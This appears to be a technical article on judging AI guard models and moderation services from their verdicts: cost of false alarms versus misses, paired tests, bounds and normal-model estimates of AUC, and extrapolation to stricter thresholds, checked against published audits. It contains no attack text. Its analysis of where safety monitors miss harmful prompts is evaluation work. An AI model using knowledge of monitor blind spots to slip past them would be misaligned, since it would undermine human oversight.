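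The same mistake is easy to make with guard models, because a test that combines blatant attack prompts with everyday requests leaves out the borderline cases. Kaur compared the prompts in two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

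The FPR also depends on the type of harmless prompt. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a detector whose threshold was set on harmless prompts with alarming wording flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. If such prompts made up 2% of harmless traffic, they would contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall FPR.

A partial remedy is to measure each kind of prompt separately and weight the results by its share of real traffic. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard on two sets of harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals (2.20%). The pooled rate of 1.83% assumes that more than half of harmless traffic resembles OR-Bench. If that share were 5%, the estimate would be 1.41%. This method requires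 a rough idea of what the traffic contains, and it cannot correct for kinds of prompts that the test left out.

### What the errors cost

To judge whether the example guard is worth using, someone has to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Call this number r. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per prompt is

π × (1 − TPR) × r + (1 − π) × FPR.

At a prevalence of 1%, the guard makes 10 misses and 495 false alarms per 10,000 prompts. Flagging nothing would make 100 misses and no false alarms, so the guard prevents 90 misses but adds 495 false alarms, which makes it the better policy if r is above 5.5. Flagging everything would make no misses but 9,900 false alarms, and it is better than the guard once r exceeds about 940. The guard is better than both policies when r is between 5.5 and about 940. Another threshold might be better still, but finding out takes more than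 one set of verdicts.

Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as *net benefit*, one of the measures that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend. It is the share of true positives minus a discounted share of false positives:

π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR / r.

If r is 20, the example guard has a net benefit of 0.0065, the same as a guard that catches 65 of the 100 harmful prompts and never raises a false alarm. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everything has −0.0395. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of the expected cost to the cost of a miss, so for a given prevalence and r, net benefit and expected cost rank guards the same way.

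A classifier that looks good may do little better than one of these two simple policies. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, using data from 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumor. The model had an AUC of 0.91. At the threshold for accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations per justified one, it flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumors. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery.

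### Testing two guards on the same prompts

An evaluator who compares two guards should send both the same prompts. Prompts on which the guards agree say nothing about which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only those on which they disagree. If b is the number of prompts that only the first guard gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

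If the guards are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose guard A catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and guard B catches 880. If A alone catches 50 and B alone catches 30, McNemar's statistic is 400/80 = 5.0, with a p-value of 0.025. If A alone catches 110 and B alone catches 90, the TPRs are the same but the statistic is only 2.0, with a p-value of 0.16. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.15 in both cases. An evaluator who knows only the two TPRs cannot distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on each prompt.

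The harmful and harmless prompts need separate tests, one for the TPR and one for the FPR. Pooling them tests for a difference in accuracy, which weights misses and false alarms equally.

Good guards rarely disagree on harmless prompts, and when disagreements are few, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and found the widely used exact one too conservative. They favor the version above or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If only the first guard is right on nine harmless prompts and only the second is right on two, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

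*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of a given size. Detecting the two-point gap between guards A and B with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 1,560 harmful prompts in the first case and 3,900 in the second. Kotawala applied the formula to 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard. Pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15, but the benchmark was still too small for the observed gap in 11 comparisons. A non-significant result on too few prompts does not show that two guards are equally good.

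### When two guards can be ranked

If one guard has a lower FPR and a lower miss rate than another, it is the better choice at every prevalence and however the user weighs the two kinds of error, as long as both rates hold on the user's traffic. Sameni calls a classifier dominant if its whole ROC curve lies above another's. Verdicts only allow guards to be compared at the thresholds their vendors chose.

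In October 2026, Faulkner and colleagues published a study mainly about predicting which verdicts are wrong. Its averages over 13 datasets show one clear ranking and leave another unsettled.

| Guard model | FPR | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 prompts at 1% prevalence | False alarms per 10,000 prompts at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.10 | 0.59 | 59 | 990 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 46 | 693 |
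| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.06 | 0.49 | 49 | 594 |

Granite Guardian has a higher miss rate and a higher false positive rate (FPR) than both Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Ranking the other two requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of prompts are harmful, Qwen3Guard makes three fewer misses per 10,000 prompts than GPT-OSS-Safeguard but raises 99 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. This break-even ratio is (1 − π)/π times the difference in FPR, divided by the difference in miss rate, where π is the proportion of prompts that are harmful. It falls to 3 if 10% of prompts are harmful and to one third if half are.

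The best choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging nothing is best if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is best from 12 to 33 times, Qwen3Guard from 33 to 200, and flagging everything above about 200.

The break-even ratio of 33 is unreliable because the published rates have only two decimals, and rounding alone would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0 to 99. The averages also give each dataset equal weight, and some datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the averages do not fit any single mix of traffic. Qwen3Guard's average accuracy of 0.68 would require about 64% of prompts to be harmful. In that mix, its lower miss rate should make it more accurate than GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but GPT-OSS-Safeguard has the higher average accuracy, 0.69. A customer choosing between the two would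 learn more from a paired test on prompts like their own.

### Comparisons that mislead

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), so it changes with the prevalence. The example guard's accuracy is 92.5% on a balanced test set. A rival with the same FPR that catches only half of all harmful prompts would score almost 95% on a set with 1% harmful prompts. The rival would have the higher published accuracy, even though it would do worse than the example guard on any set used to test both. A guard that flags nothing would score 99% on the set with 1% harmful prompts.

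F1 has the same weakness. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, and Sameni's formula for it works out as

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − π)/π).

The example guard has an F1 of 0.92 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.26 at 1%. Guards with the same F1 can also differ greatly on the same test set. On balanced data, a guard with a TPR of 0.986 and an FPR of 0.15 also has an F1 of 0.92, but it raises three times as many false alarms as the example guard. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. The first is whether the measure's expected value is best when the probabilities are correct. The second is whether the measure either keeps statistical performance separate from usefulness or properly weighs the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both. A paper that reports F1 should therefore also report the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence.

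A third mistake is to treat a difference in thresholds as a difference in quality. *HE-Guardrail* found that the guards JBShield and GradSafe flagged only one and three of the 1,805 harmless prompts, respectively, while Llama Guard flagged 33. It attributes their low false positive rates to more permissive rules, since Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

Changing the threshold alone can change a classifier's rank. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8B Qwen3Guard model averages 87.1 in "loose" mode, which passes "controversial" prompts, and 78.9 in "strict" mode, which flags them. It ranks above ShieldGemma-9B (86.0) in loose mode but below WildGuard-7B (80.1) in strict mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates the model's average from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Users have to choose a mode before they know which prompts will arrive,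 so a fair comparison would use one mode throughout.

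## Estimating the area under the curve from one operating point

The AUC would allow a fairer comparison of guards whose vendors chose different thresholds, but calculating it requires scores. An evaluator who has verdicts from a single threshold can still bound the AUC, and can narrow the bounds by assuming more about the hidden scores. The table shows the results for the example guard, which has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

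| Assumption | AUC |
|---|---|
| The guard flags every input whose score is above a fixed threshold | 0.855 to 0.995 |
| In addition, a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of harm | 0.925 to 0.990 |
| The scores fit the equal-variance normal model | 0.981 |

### Pairs with the same verdict

The example guard's verdicts put 85.5% of harmful–harmless pairs in the right order and 0.5% in the wrong order. In the other 14%, both prompts get the same verdict, and their hidden scores could be in either order. The AUC is 0.855 if all of these pairs are in the wrong order and 0.995 if all are in the right order. In general,

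TPR × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR).

Sameni derives the same limits from the fact that the ROC curve never falls as the FPR grows. Sets A and B, the two invented sets of scores that produce the same 30 verdicts, have AUCs exactly at these limits, 0.995 and 0.855, so no narrower limits are possible without a further assumption.

These limits are often too wide to be useful. Llama Guard 3 has a TPR of 0.56 and an FPR of 0.026 on Taiwanese prompts, so its AUC there could be anywhere from 0.549 to 0.989.

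### When a higher score always means more risk

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the share of harmful inputs with that score divided by the share of harmless inputs with it. A slope of 3 means that the score is three times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. If a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of harm as a lower one, the slope never increases from left to right, and the curve is *concave*. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, prove that a classifier has such a curve if it ranks inputs by this ratio.

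Sets A and B both break the rule. In set B, a harmless prompt has the highest score, and in set A, a harmless prompt at 0.55 scores higher than a harmful one at 0.45. This could easily happen by chance in a sample of 30 prompts, so the concavity assumption applies to the guard's curve over all the prompts it might receive.

A concave curve cannot go below the straight lines that join the operating point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the area under those lines is a lower limit on the area under the curve. That limit is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, or 0.925 for the example guard. Statistical software calculates the same value from verdicts.

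The upper limit takes a few more steps. At any point on a concave curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and is nowhere below it. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot, and the curve cannot enter that triangle. If the line has slope m, the triangle's height is (1 − TPR) + m × FPR and its width is the height divided by m. Its area is therefore

[(1 − TPR) + m × FPR]² / (2m).

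The evaluator does not know m, so the limit comes from the slope that makes the triangle as small as possible. That slope is (1 − TPR)/FPR, which gives an area of 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR). Hence

AUC ≤ 1 − 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR).

For the example guard, the best slope is 2. The line runs from (0, 0.80) to (0.10, 1), with the operating point at its midpoint, and cuts off an area of 0.01, which gives a limit of 0.990. A guard reaches this limit if 80% of harmful prompts score above every harmless prompt, 90% of harmless prompts score below every harmful prompt, and the remaining prompts' scores are unrelated to whether they are harmful.

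This formula holds only when the TPR is at least 0.5 and the FPR is at most 0.5. Outside that range, the line with the best slope would pass below (0, 0) or (1, 1), which the curve must reach. The upper limit is then 1 − FPR/(2 × TPR) if the TPR is below 0.5, and 1 − (1 − TPR)/(2 × (1 − FPR)) if the FPR is above 0.5.

For Llama Guard 3, concavity narrows the AUC range to 0.769–0.977. It does not settle the earlier comparison between the example guard and a rival with an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.75, because the rival's AUC range, 0.870–0.995, contains the example guard's entire range.

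### The equal-variance normal model

To get a single number, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the curve. The usual choice is the equal-variance normal model, which assumes that some order-preserving rescaling turns the scores of harmful and harmless inputs into two normal distributions with the same spread. The original scores need not be normal, because such a rescaling changes neither the verdicts nor the AUC.

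Let the common standard deviation be the unit of measurement. Since 5% of harmless prompts score above the threshold, the threshold must be 1.645 units above their mean. Since 90% of harmful prompts score above it, it must be 1.282 units below theirs. The two means are therefore 2.93 units apart. Psychologists call this distance d′ ("d-prime"), and its general formula is

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. They use d′ to separate how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart from how readily that person answers "yes". An evaluator faces the same problem with a guard whose threshold is unknown.

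The AUC follows from d′. If one draws a harmful and a harmless prompt at random, the difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean d′ and variance 2. The harmful prompt has the higher score with probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the example guard this is Φ(2.07), or 0.981. The rival has a d′ of 3.00 and an estimated AUC of 0.983. Under the normal model, then, the two guards are almost equally good and differ mainly in their thresholds. Llama Guard 3 has an estimated AUC of 0.931.

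### What happens if the spreads differ

Harmful prompts may well have more widely spread scores than harmless ones, for instance because they range from blatant to heavily disguised. For normal scores with unequal spreads, Sameni gives the AUC as Φ(d/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where d is the distance between the means and σ₁² and σ₂² are the two variances. The evaluator cannot determine the ratio of the spreads from one operating point and so has to guess it.

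For the example guard, the guess has little effect on the AUC. The AUC is 0.970 if the harmful scores have twice the spread of the harmless ones, and 0.980 if they have half the spread. No ratio of the two spreads gives an AUC above 0.982.

Other operating points are less forgiving. Suppose that a classifier's harmful scores have five thirds of the spread of its harmless scores and that its true AUC is 0.900. An evaluator who applies the equal-variance formula gets a different answer at each threshold:

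| FPR | TPR | Estimated AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.539 | 0.957 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| 0.20 | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 0.933 | 0.855 | 0.900 |

The estimate is most accurate where the FPR and the miss rate are about equal. It is too high at stricter thresholds and too low at looser ones. If the harmless scores had the wider spread, this pattern would be reversed. A vendor who moved this classifier's threshold from an FPR of 0.20 to 0.01 would seem to have improved it greatly, although its ranking of inputs had not changed. Testing more prompts would not correct this error, because it would reduce only the random variation in the estimate.

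Safety classifiers usually operate at a low FPR and a much higher miss rate, where estimating the area from one operating point can produce a large error. If two classifiers have similar thresholds, their estimates are likely to have similar errors, so the difference between the estimates is more reliable than either estimate alone.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed is a strong assumption. Researchers in medical imaging routinely make it, so *ROC and the Bounds on Tail Probabilities* (Clarkson, Denny and Shepp, 2009) studies what can be guaranteed without it. In one example, two score distributions have equal spreads and means 4.9 standard deviations apart. If both are normal, the AUC is above 0.9996. If each is only known to have a single peak, with a further technical condition on one of them, the paper guarantees only that the AUC is at least 0.5. The paper warns that claimed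 differences between imaging methods may result from assuming normality.

### Margins of error for the estimate

The formula treats the TPR and the FPR as known, but an evaluator has to estimate them from a limited number of prompts. If the example guard's rates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, an approximate 95% interval for its AUC under the normal model is 0.955 to 0.993. With 1,000 of each, it is 0.974 to 0.986. These intervals account for sampling error but not for any error in the normal model's assumptions.

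The formula fails when a guard makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of flags in each class and 1 to the number of prompts. Suppose a guard catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and raises no false alarms on 100 harmless ones. The adjusted rates are 0.896 and 0.005, which give a d′ of 3.84. With no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts instead, d′ would be 4.55. The sample size limits how low the adjusted FPR can be, so equally good guards can get different values if they are tested on different numbers of prompts. When a guard raises no false alarms, it is safer to use the upper confidence limit for the FPR in the formula and report the result as a cautious estimate.

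### The index A′

Psychologists have long wanted a measure that needs only one operating point and no assumptions. In 1964 Pollack and Norman proposed the index now known as A′ ("A-prime"). Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, describe its construction and history. One draws a line from (0, 0) through the operating point to the top of the plot, and another from (1, 1) through the operating point to the left edge. Between these lines and the lower limit for a concave curve are two triangles, which the true curve may or may not include. A′ is the area under the lower limit plus half the area of both triangles:

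A′ = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)(1 + TPR − FPR) / [4 × TPR × (1 − FPR)].

For the example guard it is 0.960.

Many users took A′ to be the average of the smallest and the largest possible area under a concave curve. It is not, because no concave curve can include both triangles in full. Such a curve would have to become steeper at the operating point. Including both triangles gives the example guard an area of 0.995, above the true limit of 0.990. Smith (1995), in *Clarification of Sensitivity Measure A*, pointed out that users misunderstood the index and proposed a replacement with the meaning they had in mind. Zhang and Mueller then found an error in Smith's calculations and published a corrected index, A. When the TPR is at least 0.5 and the FPR at most 0.5, it is

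A = 3/4 + (TPR − FPR)/4 − FPR × (1 − TPR).

The example guard has an A of 0.9575, halfway between the concave limits of 0.925 and 0.990. *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics*, from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, provides code for all values of the two rates. Its formulas for the other cases also give the midpoint of the concave limits.

The correction is small. Believing that A′ makes no assumptions about how the scores are distributed is a more serious mistake. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited A′ or a related index of response bias, and examined a random sample of 40. Of the 28 that used the indices to analyze data, 25 gave as the reason that the indices supposedly make no such assumptions.

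Any formula that measures quality from one operating point gives the same value to every point along some curve. For A′, these curves roughly match those of logistic distributions when the classifier is weak and rectangular ones when it is strong. If the classifier's real ROC curve has a different shape, the index changes with the threshold. The corrected index, A, has the same weakness. If the example guard fits the normal model exactly, its A falls from 0.958 to 0.926 when its vendor tightens the threshold to an FPR of 1%, while its AUC stays at 0.981.

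The limits on the area are safer to use than their midpoint because they require only that the curve be concave. Concavity doesn't make the middle of the range more likely than any other part.

### A test on five moderation services

Testing how well these methods work requires classifiers with published error rates and a published AUC. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) provides both for five commercial services that detect hate speech: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. All five return scores for several categories of content, so the researchers could calculate an AUC as well as error rates.

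The researchers used four datasets. Civil Comments contains long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate speech in both is mostly explicit. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-generated, and SBIC focus on implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs. The datasets range from about 7,800 to 50,000 texts, so sampling error explains little of the results below. They measured the services between March and July 2024, so the figures apply to the versions available then.

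The first three columns of numbers below are the published results. The normal estimates, errors and concave limits are new calculations from the published rates and do not appear in the audit.

| Dataset and service | FPR | Miss rate | Published AUC | Normal estimate | Error | Concave limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: Amazon | 0.072 | 0.519 | 0.792 | 0.841 | +0.049 | 0.70–0.93 |
| ToxiGen: Google | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.650 | 0.677 | +0.027 | 0.63–0.72 |
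| ToxiGen: OpenAI | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.872 | 0.924 | +0.052 | 0.81–0.96 |
| ToxiGen: Microsoft | 0.164 | 0.639 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.60–0.77 |
| ToxiGen: Perspective | 0.012 | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.867 | +0.038 | 0.62–0.98 |
| Civil Comments: Amazon | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.974 | 0.978 | +0.004 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Civil Comments: Google | 0.584 | 0.018 | 0.674 | 0.909 | +0.235 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Civil Comments: OpenAI | 0.171 | 0.256 | 0.869 | 0.872 | +0.003 | 0.79–0.91 |
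| Civil Comments: Microsoft | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.817 | 0.840 | +0.023 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Civil Comments: Perspective | 0.033 | 0.209 | 0.972 | 0.969 | −0.003 | 0.88–0.99 |
| HateXplain: Amazon | 0.442 | 0.200 | 0.751 | 0.757 | +0.006 | 0.68–0.82 |
| HateXplain: Google | 0.768 | 0.040 | 0.522 | 0.764 | +0.242 | 0.60–0.91 |
| HateXplain: OpenAI | 0.411 | 0.089 | 0.873 | 0.867 | −0.006 | 0.75–0.93 |
| HateXplain: Microsoft | 0.612 | 0.103 | 0.665 | 0.756 | +0.091 | 0.64–0.87 |
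| HateXplain: Perspective | 0.423 | 0.206 | 0.702 | 0.763 | +0.061 | 0.69–0.83 |
| SBIC: Amazon | 0.129 | 0.251 | 0.727 | 0.899 | +0.172 | 0.81–0.94 |
| SBIC: Google | 0.503 | 0.224 | 0.662 | 0.702 | +0.040 | 0.64–0.77 |
| SBIC: OpenAI | 0.090 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.813 | +0.002 | 0.69–0.90 |
| SBIC: Microsoft | 0.320 | 0.420 | 0.681 | 0.682 | +0.001 | 0.63–0.73 |
| SBIC: Perspective | 0.218 | 0.550 | 0.739 | 0.678 | −0.061 | 0.62–0.76 |

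The normal model has a median error of 0.032 and a worst error of 0.242. Its estimate is within 0.01 of the published AUC in eight of the 20 rows and too high in 16. Zhang and Mueller's index A does about as well, with a median error of 0.029 and a worst error of 0.233, though it comes within 0.01 in only three rows. When software is given verdicts instead of scores, it uses the lower concave limit as its estimate, which has a median error of 0.072.

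All 20 published AUCs are within the widest limits, which need no assumption about the curve's shape. Seventeen are within the limits for a concave curve, which have a median width of 0.14.

The normal model was much more accurate at thresholds that a platform might use. In the 16 rows where the service flagged less than half of the harmless texts, the median error was 0.015. In the other four, the errors ranged from 0.040 to 0.242.

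### Probable misprints

Two of the larger errors may come from mistakes in the published figures. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, an FPR of 0.056 and a miss rate of 0.332 would give an accuracy of 0.806 on a dataset with classes of equal size, but the published accuracy is 0.703. A miss rate of about 0.54 would match that accuracy. With that miss rate, the normal estimate is 0.855, only 0.017 below the published AUC.

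Perspective's AUC and F1 on HateXplain seem to be swapped. The accuracies for this dataset imply that about 59% of its posts are hateful. With that share, Perspective's average F1 over the two classes, weighted by class size, is 0.702, the number printed as its AUC. The same calculation comes within 0.003 of the printed F1 for Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft. If Perspective's true AUC is 0.751, the number printed as its F1, the error in the estimate falls from 0.061 to 0.012. Correcting both rows would reduce the normal model's median error to 0.020.

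### Three failures of concavity

The three worst estimates are for Google on Civil Comments and HateXplain and for Amazon on SBIC. In all three, the published AUC is below the lower concave limit, so no other concave model could have matched it either. The withheld scores must have ranked items within each verdict group worse than random.

If each hateful text in SBIC is paired with each harmless one, Amazon's verdicts put 65.2% of the pairs in the right order and tie another 31.5% by giving both texts the same verdict. For the AUC to be 0.727, only 24% of the tied pairs can be in the right order, whereas random scores would get half of them right. The corresponding figures for Google are 46% on Civil Comments and 40% on HateXplain.

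A real classifier can rank inputs backwards in part of its range. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services relied heavily on words for social groups, so a harmless post that mentions Jewish people or Muslims can get a high score. They calculated an AUC for each group on a sample in which half the texts were about that group and half were drawn from the whole dataset. On HateXplain, Google's AUC was 0.31 on the sample for Jewish people and 0.42 on the sample for Muslims, both worse than chance. These results make a real dent in Google's ROC curve plausible on that dataset.

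It is harder to believe in Amazon's case. Even if every pair of flagged texts were in the wrong order, at most 34% of the pairs of passed texts could be in the right order. The scores below the threshold would have to be strongly misleading on a dataset where about 80% of the verdicts were right.

A more likely explanation is that the verdicts and the AUC came from different outputs. Each service returns scores for many categories. Google's include "Toxic", "Insult", "Religion & belief", "Politics" and "Finance". Hartmann and colleagues selected the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them. If the verdicts depended on one set of categories and the AUC on another, or if each category had its own threshold, the operating point need not be on the published ROC curve, and none of the limits would apply. A misprint in the AUC could produce the same discrepancy.

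Some services score a text in several categories and flag it if any score passes its category's threshold, so no single score determines the flag. Before estimating an AUC, the evaluator should find out whether the service uses a single score. If the documentation doesn't make this clear, the evaluator should treat the estimate as describing a hypothetical single-score classifier with the same error rates.

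### Ranking services by the estimate

Even a rough estimate can correct for an unusual threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts and missed three quarters of the hateful ones. It ranked fourth of the five services by accuracy (0.616) but second by AUC (0.829), and the normal estimate also ranks it second. Hartmann and colleagues noticed that AUCs tended to be higher than accuracies in their audit and suggested that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors.

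The normal estimate picks the service with the highest AUC on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, SBIC, it puts Amazon ahead of OpenAI. The estimate is less reliable lower in the rankings. On Civil Comments, it puts Google third, ahead of OpenAI and Microsoft, although Google had the lowest AUC. On HateXplain, the estimates for the four services other than OpenAI are within 0.008 of one another, but their published AUCs range from 0.522 to 0.751. The concave limits for those four overlap heavily, so an evaluator who reported the limits with the estimates would have had no grounds for ranking the services.

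## Estimating performance at a stricter false positive rate

The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so it can hide large differences at the thresholds operators use. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of PromptGuard, Meta's jailbreak detector, on the same English prompts. The older version had an AUC of 0.987 and the newer one 0.98. At an FPR of 1%, the older version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the newer one 97.5%.

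### Why the limit is often 1% or less

When harm is rare, even a small FPR produces many false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, the example guard's 495 false alarms per 10,000 prompts would fall to 99 at an FPR of 1% and to about 10 at 0.1%. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that deployed classifiers often need an FPR below 1%, because blocking legitimate requests may drive users away. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports TPRs at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares safety classifiers partly by how often they refused real traffic in their first week of deployment.

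An evaluator often has verdicts from a looser threshold than the one they want to assess. The example guard has a TPR of 0.90 at an FPR of 0.05. A customer who finds 495 false alarms too many would want to know how much harm the guard would still catch if the vendor tightened the threshold to an FPR of 0.01.

### What one operating point allows

Without further assumptions, the answer could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Sets A and B, the two invented sets of scores that produce the same 30 verdicts, reach the two ends of this range when the threshold rises.

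If the ROC curve is concave, it can't pass below the straight line from (0, 0) to the operating point, so the TPR at an FPR of 1% is at least 0.90 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.18. This is a weak guarantee, since the customer could get the same result without the vendor's help by ignoring four out of five flags at random. Concavity hardly changes the upper limit, which is just under 0.90.

The equal-variance normal model again gives a single number. The distance d′ between the two means is 2.93 for the example guard, and the TPR at any other false positive rate f is

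TPR(f) = Φ(d′ + z(f)).

This gives a true positive rate of 0.73 at an FPR of 1% and 0.43 at 0.1%. If the estimates were right, then at a prevalence of 1%, lowering the FPR to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 42%, and lowering it to 0.1% would raise the share to 81%.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumption of equal spreads. If b is the spread of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores, the formula becomes

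z(TPR(f)) = z(0.90) + b × (z(f) − z(0.05)).

An error in b is multiplied by the distance from the observed point to the target FPR, measured in standard deviations of the harmless scores. That distance is 0.68 for an FPR of 1% and 1.45 for an FPR of 0.1%. Every row of the table fits the example guard's verdicts exactly.

| b | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
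| 0.7 | 0.977 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 1.3 | 0.981 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The AUC barely changes, but the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% ranges from 0.05 to 0.71. Even moderate differences in spread (b = 0.7 or 1.3) are enough to change the ranking of the example guard and its rival, which has a TPR of 0.75 at an FPR of 1%.

### A test on a guard that reasons

Some guard models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to do this and tested it on nine sets of labeled prompts or chatbot answers. They used the probability of the word "Unsafe" after the reasoning as the score, and applied a threshold of 0.5 to get the verdict. They published both the verdicts' error rates and the true TPRs at stricter thresholds, so we can use their results to check how well the normal model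 extrapolates.

The floors and predictions below are new calculations from the verdicts' error rates and do not appear in the study. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Verdict FPR | Verdict TPR | Concave floor at 1% FPR | Predicted TPR at 1% | Actual TPR at 1% | Predicted TPR at 5% | Actual TPR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7 | 88.4 | 13 | 64 | 27.3 | 85 | 74.3 |
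| WildGuard prompts | 7.9 | 88.3 | 11 | 61 | 23.7 | 83 | 72.1 |
| WildGuard answers | 9.3 | 55.0 | 6 | 19 | 6.1 | 42 | 45.2 |
| AegisSafety | 11.0 | 86.6 | 8 | 50 | 22.4 | 75 | 73.7 |
| BeaverTails | 14.3 | 71.0 | 5 | 24 | 8.4 | 49 | 36.7 |
| XSTest | 17.9 | 97.4 | 5 | 70 | 0.0 | 89 | 2.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 23.8 | 52.7 | 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 19 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.8 | 95.2 | 4 | 51 | 19.0 | 76 | 55.0 |
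| HarmBench | 44.1 | 89.0 | 2 | 17 | 0.0 | 39 | 0.4 |

At an FPR of 1%, every prediction is more than twice the actual TPR. On all nine datasets, the actual TPR is closer to the concave floor than to the normal estimate, and on three it is below the floor. The median error grows with distance from the observed point, from 11 percentage points at an FPR of 5% to 21 points at 3% and 28 points at 1%. On AegisSafety, the prediction is almost right at 5% but more than twice the actual TPR at 1%.

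Some of these datasets are small. The published percentages imply that AegisSafety has about 127 harmless prompts and XSTest about 368 harmless answers, so an FPR of 1% allows only one false alarm on the first and three on the second. A few harmless examples with unusually high scores could therefore greatly lower the measured TPR. But the estimates were also far too high on the other datasets, and chance alone would not make all nine too high.

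The study also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, without fine-tuning it for safety. The normal model again overestimates the TPR at a 1% FPR on all nine datasets, with a median error of 38 points. On XSTest, QwQ's verdicts had an FPR of 5.2% and a TPR of 94.9%. The normal model predicts a TPR of 92% at a 3% FPR, which matches the actual 92.3%. At 1% it predicts 83%, but the actual TPR is only 25.6%. Checking the normal model at 3% would therefore have given an evaluator good reason to trust it, even though its estimate at 1% was far too high.

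### The same test without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned model without letting it reason first. For these runs they published TPRs at several fixed FPRs but not the error rates of the verdicts themselves, so the test has to start from the TPR at 5% FPR. For a fair comparison, the table uses the same starting point for the runs with reasoning. Each cell gives the predicted TPR followed by the actual one, in percent. The predictions are again new calculations.

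| Dataset | Without reasoning, 1% FPR | Without reasoning, 0.1% FPR | With reasoning, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 65 / 63.0 | 36 / 40.1 | 49 / 27.3 |
| WildGuard prompts | 56 / 60.2 | 27 / 33.3 | 46 / 23.7 |
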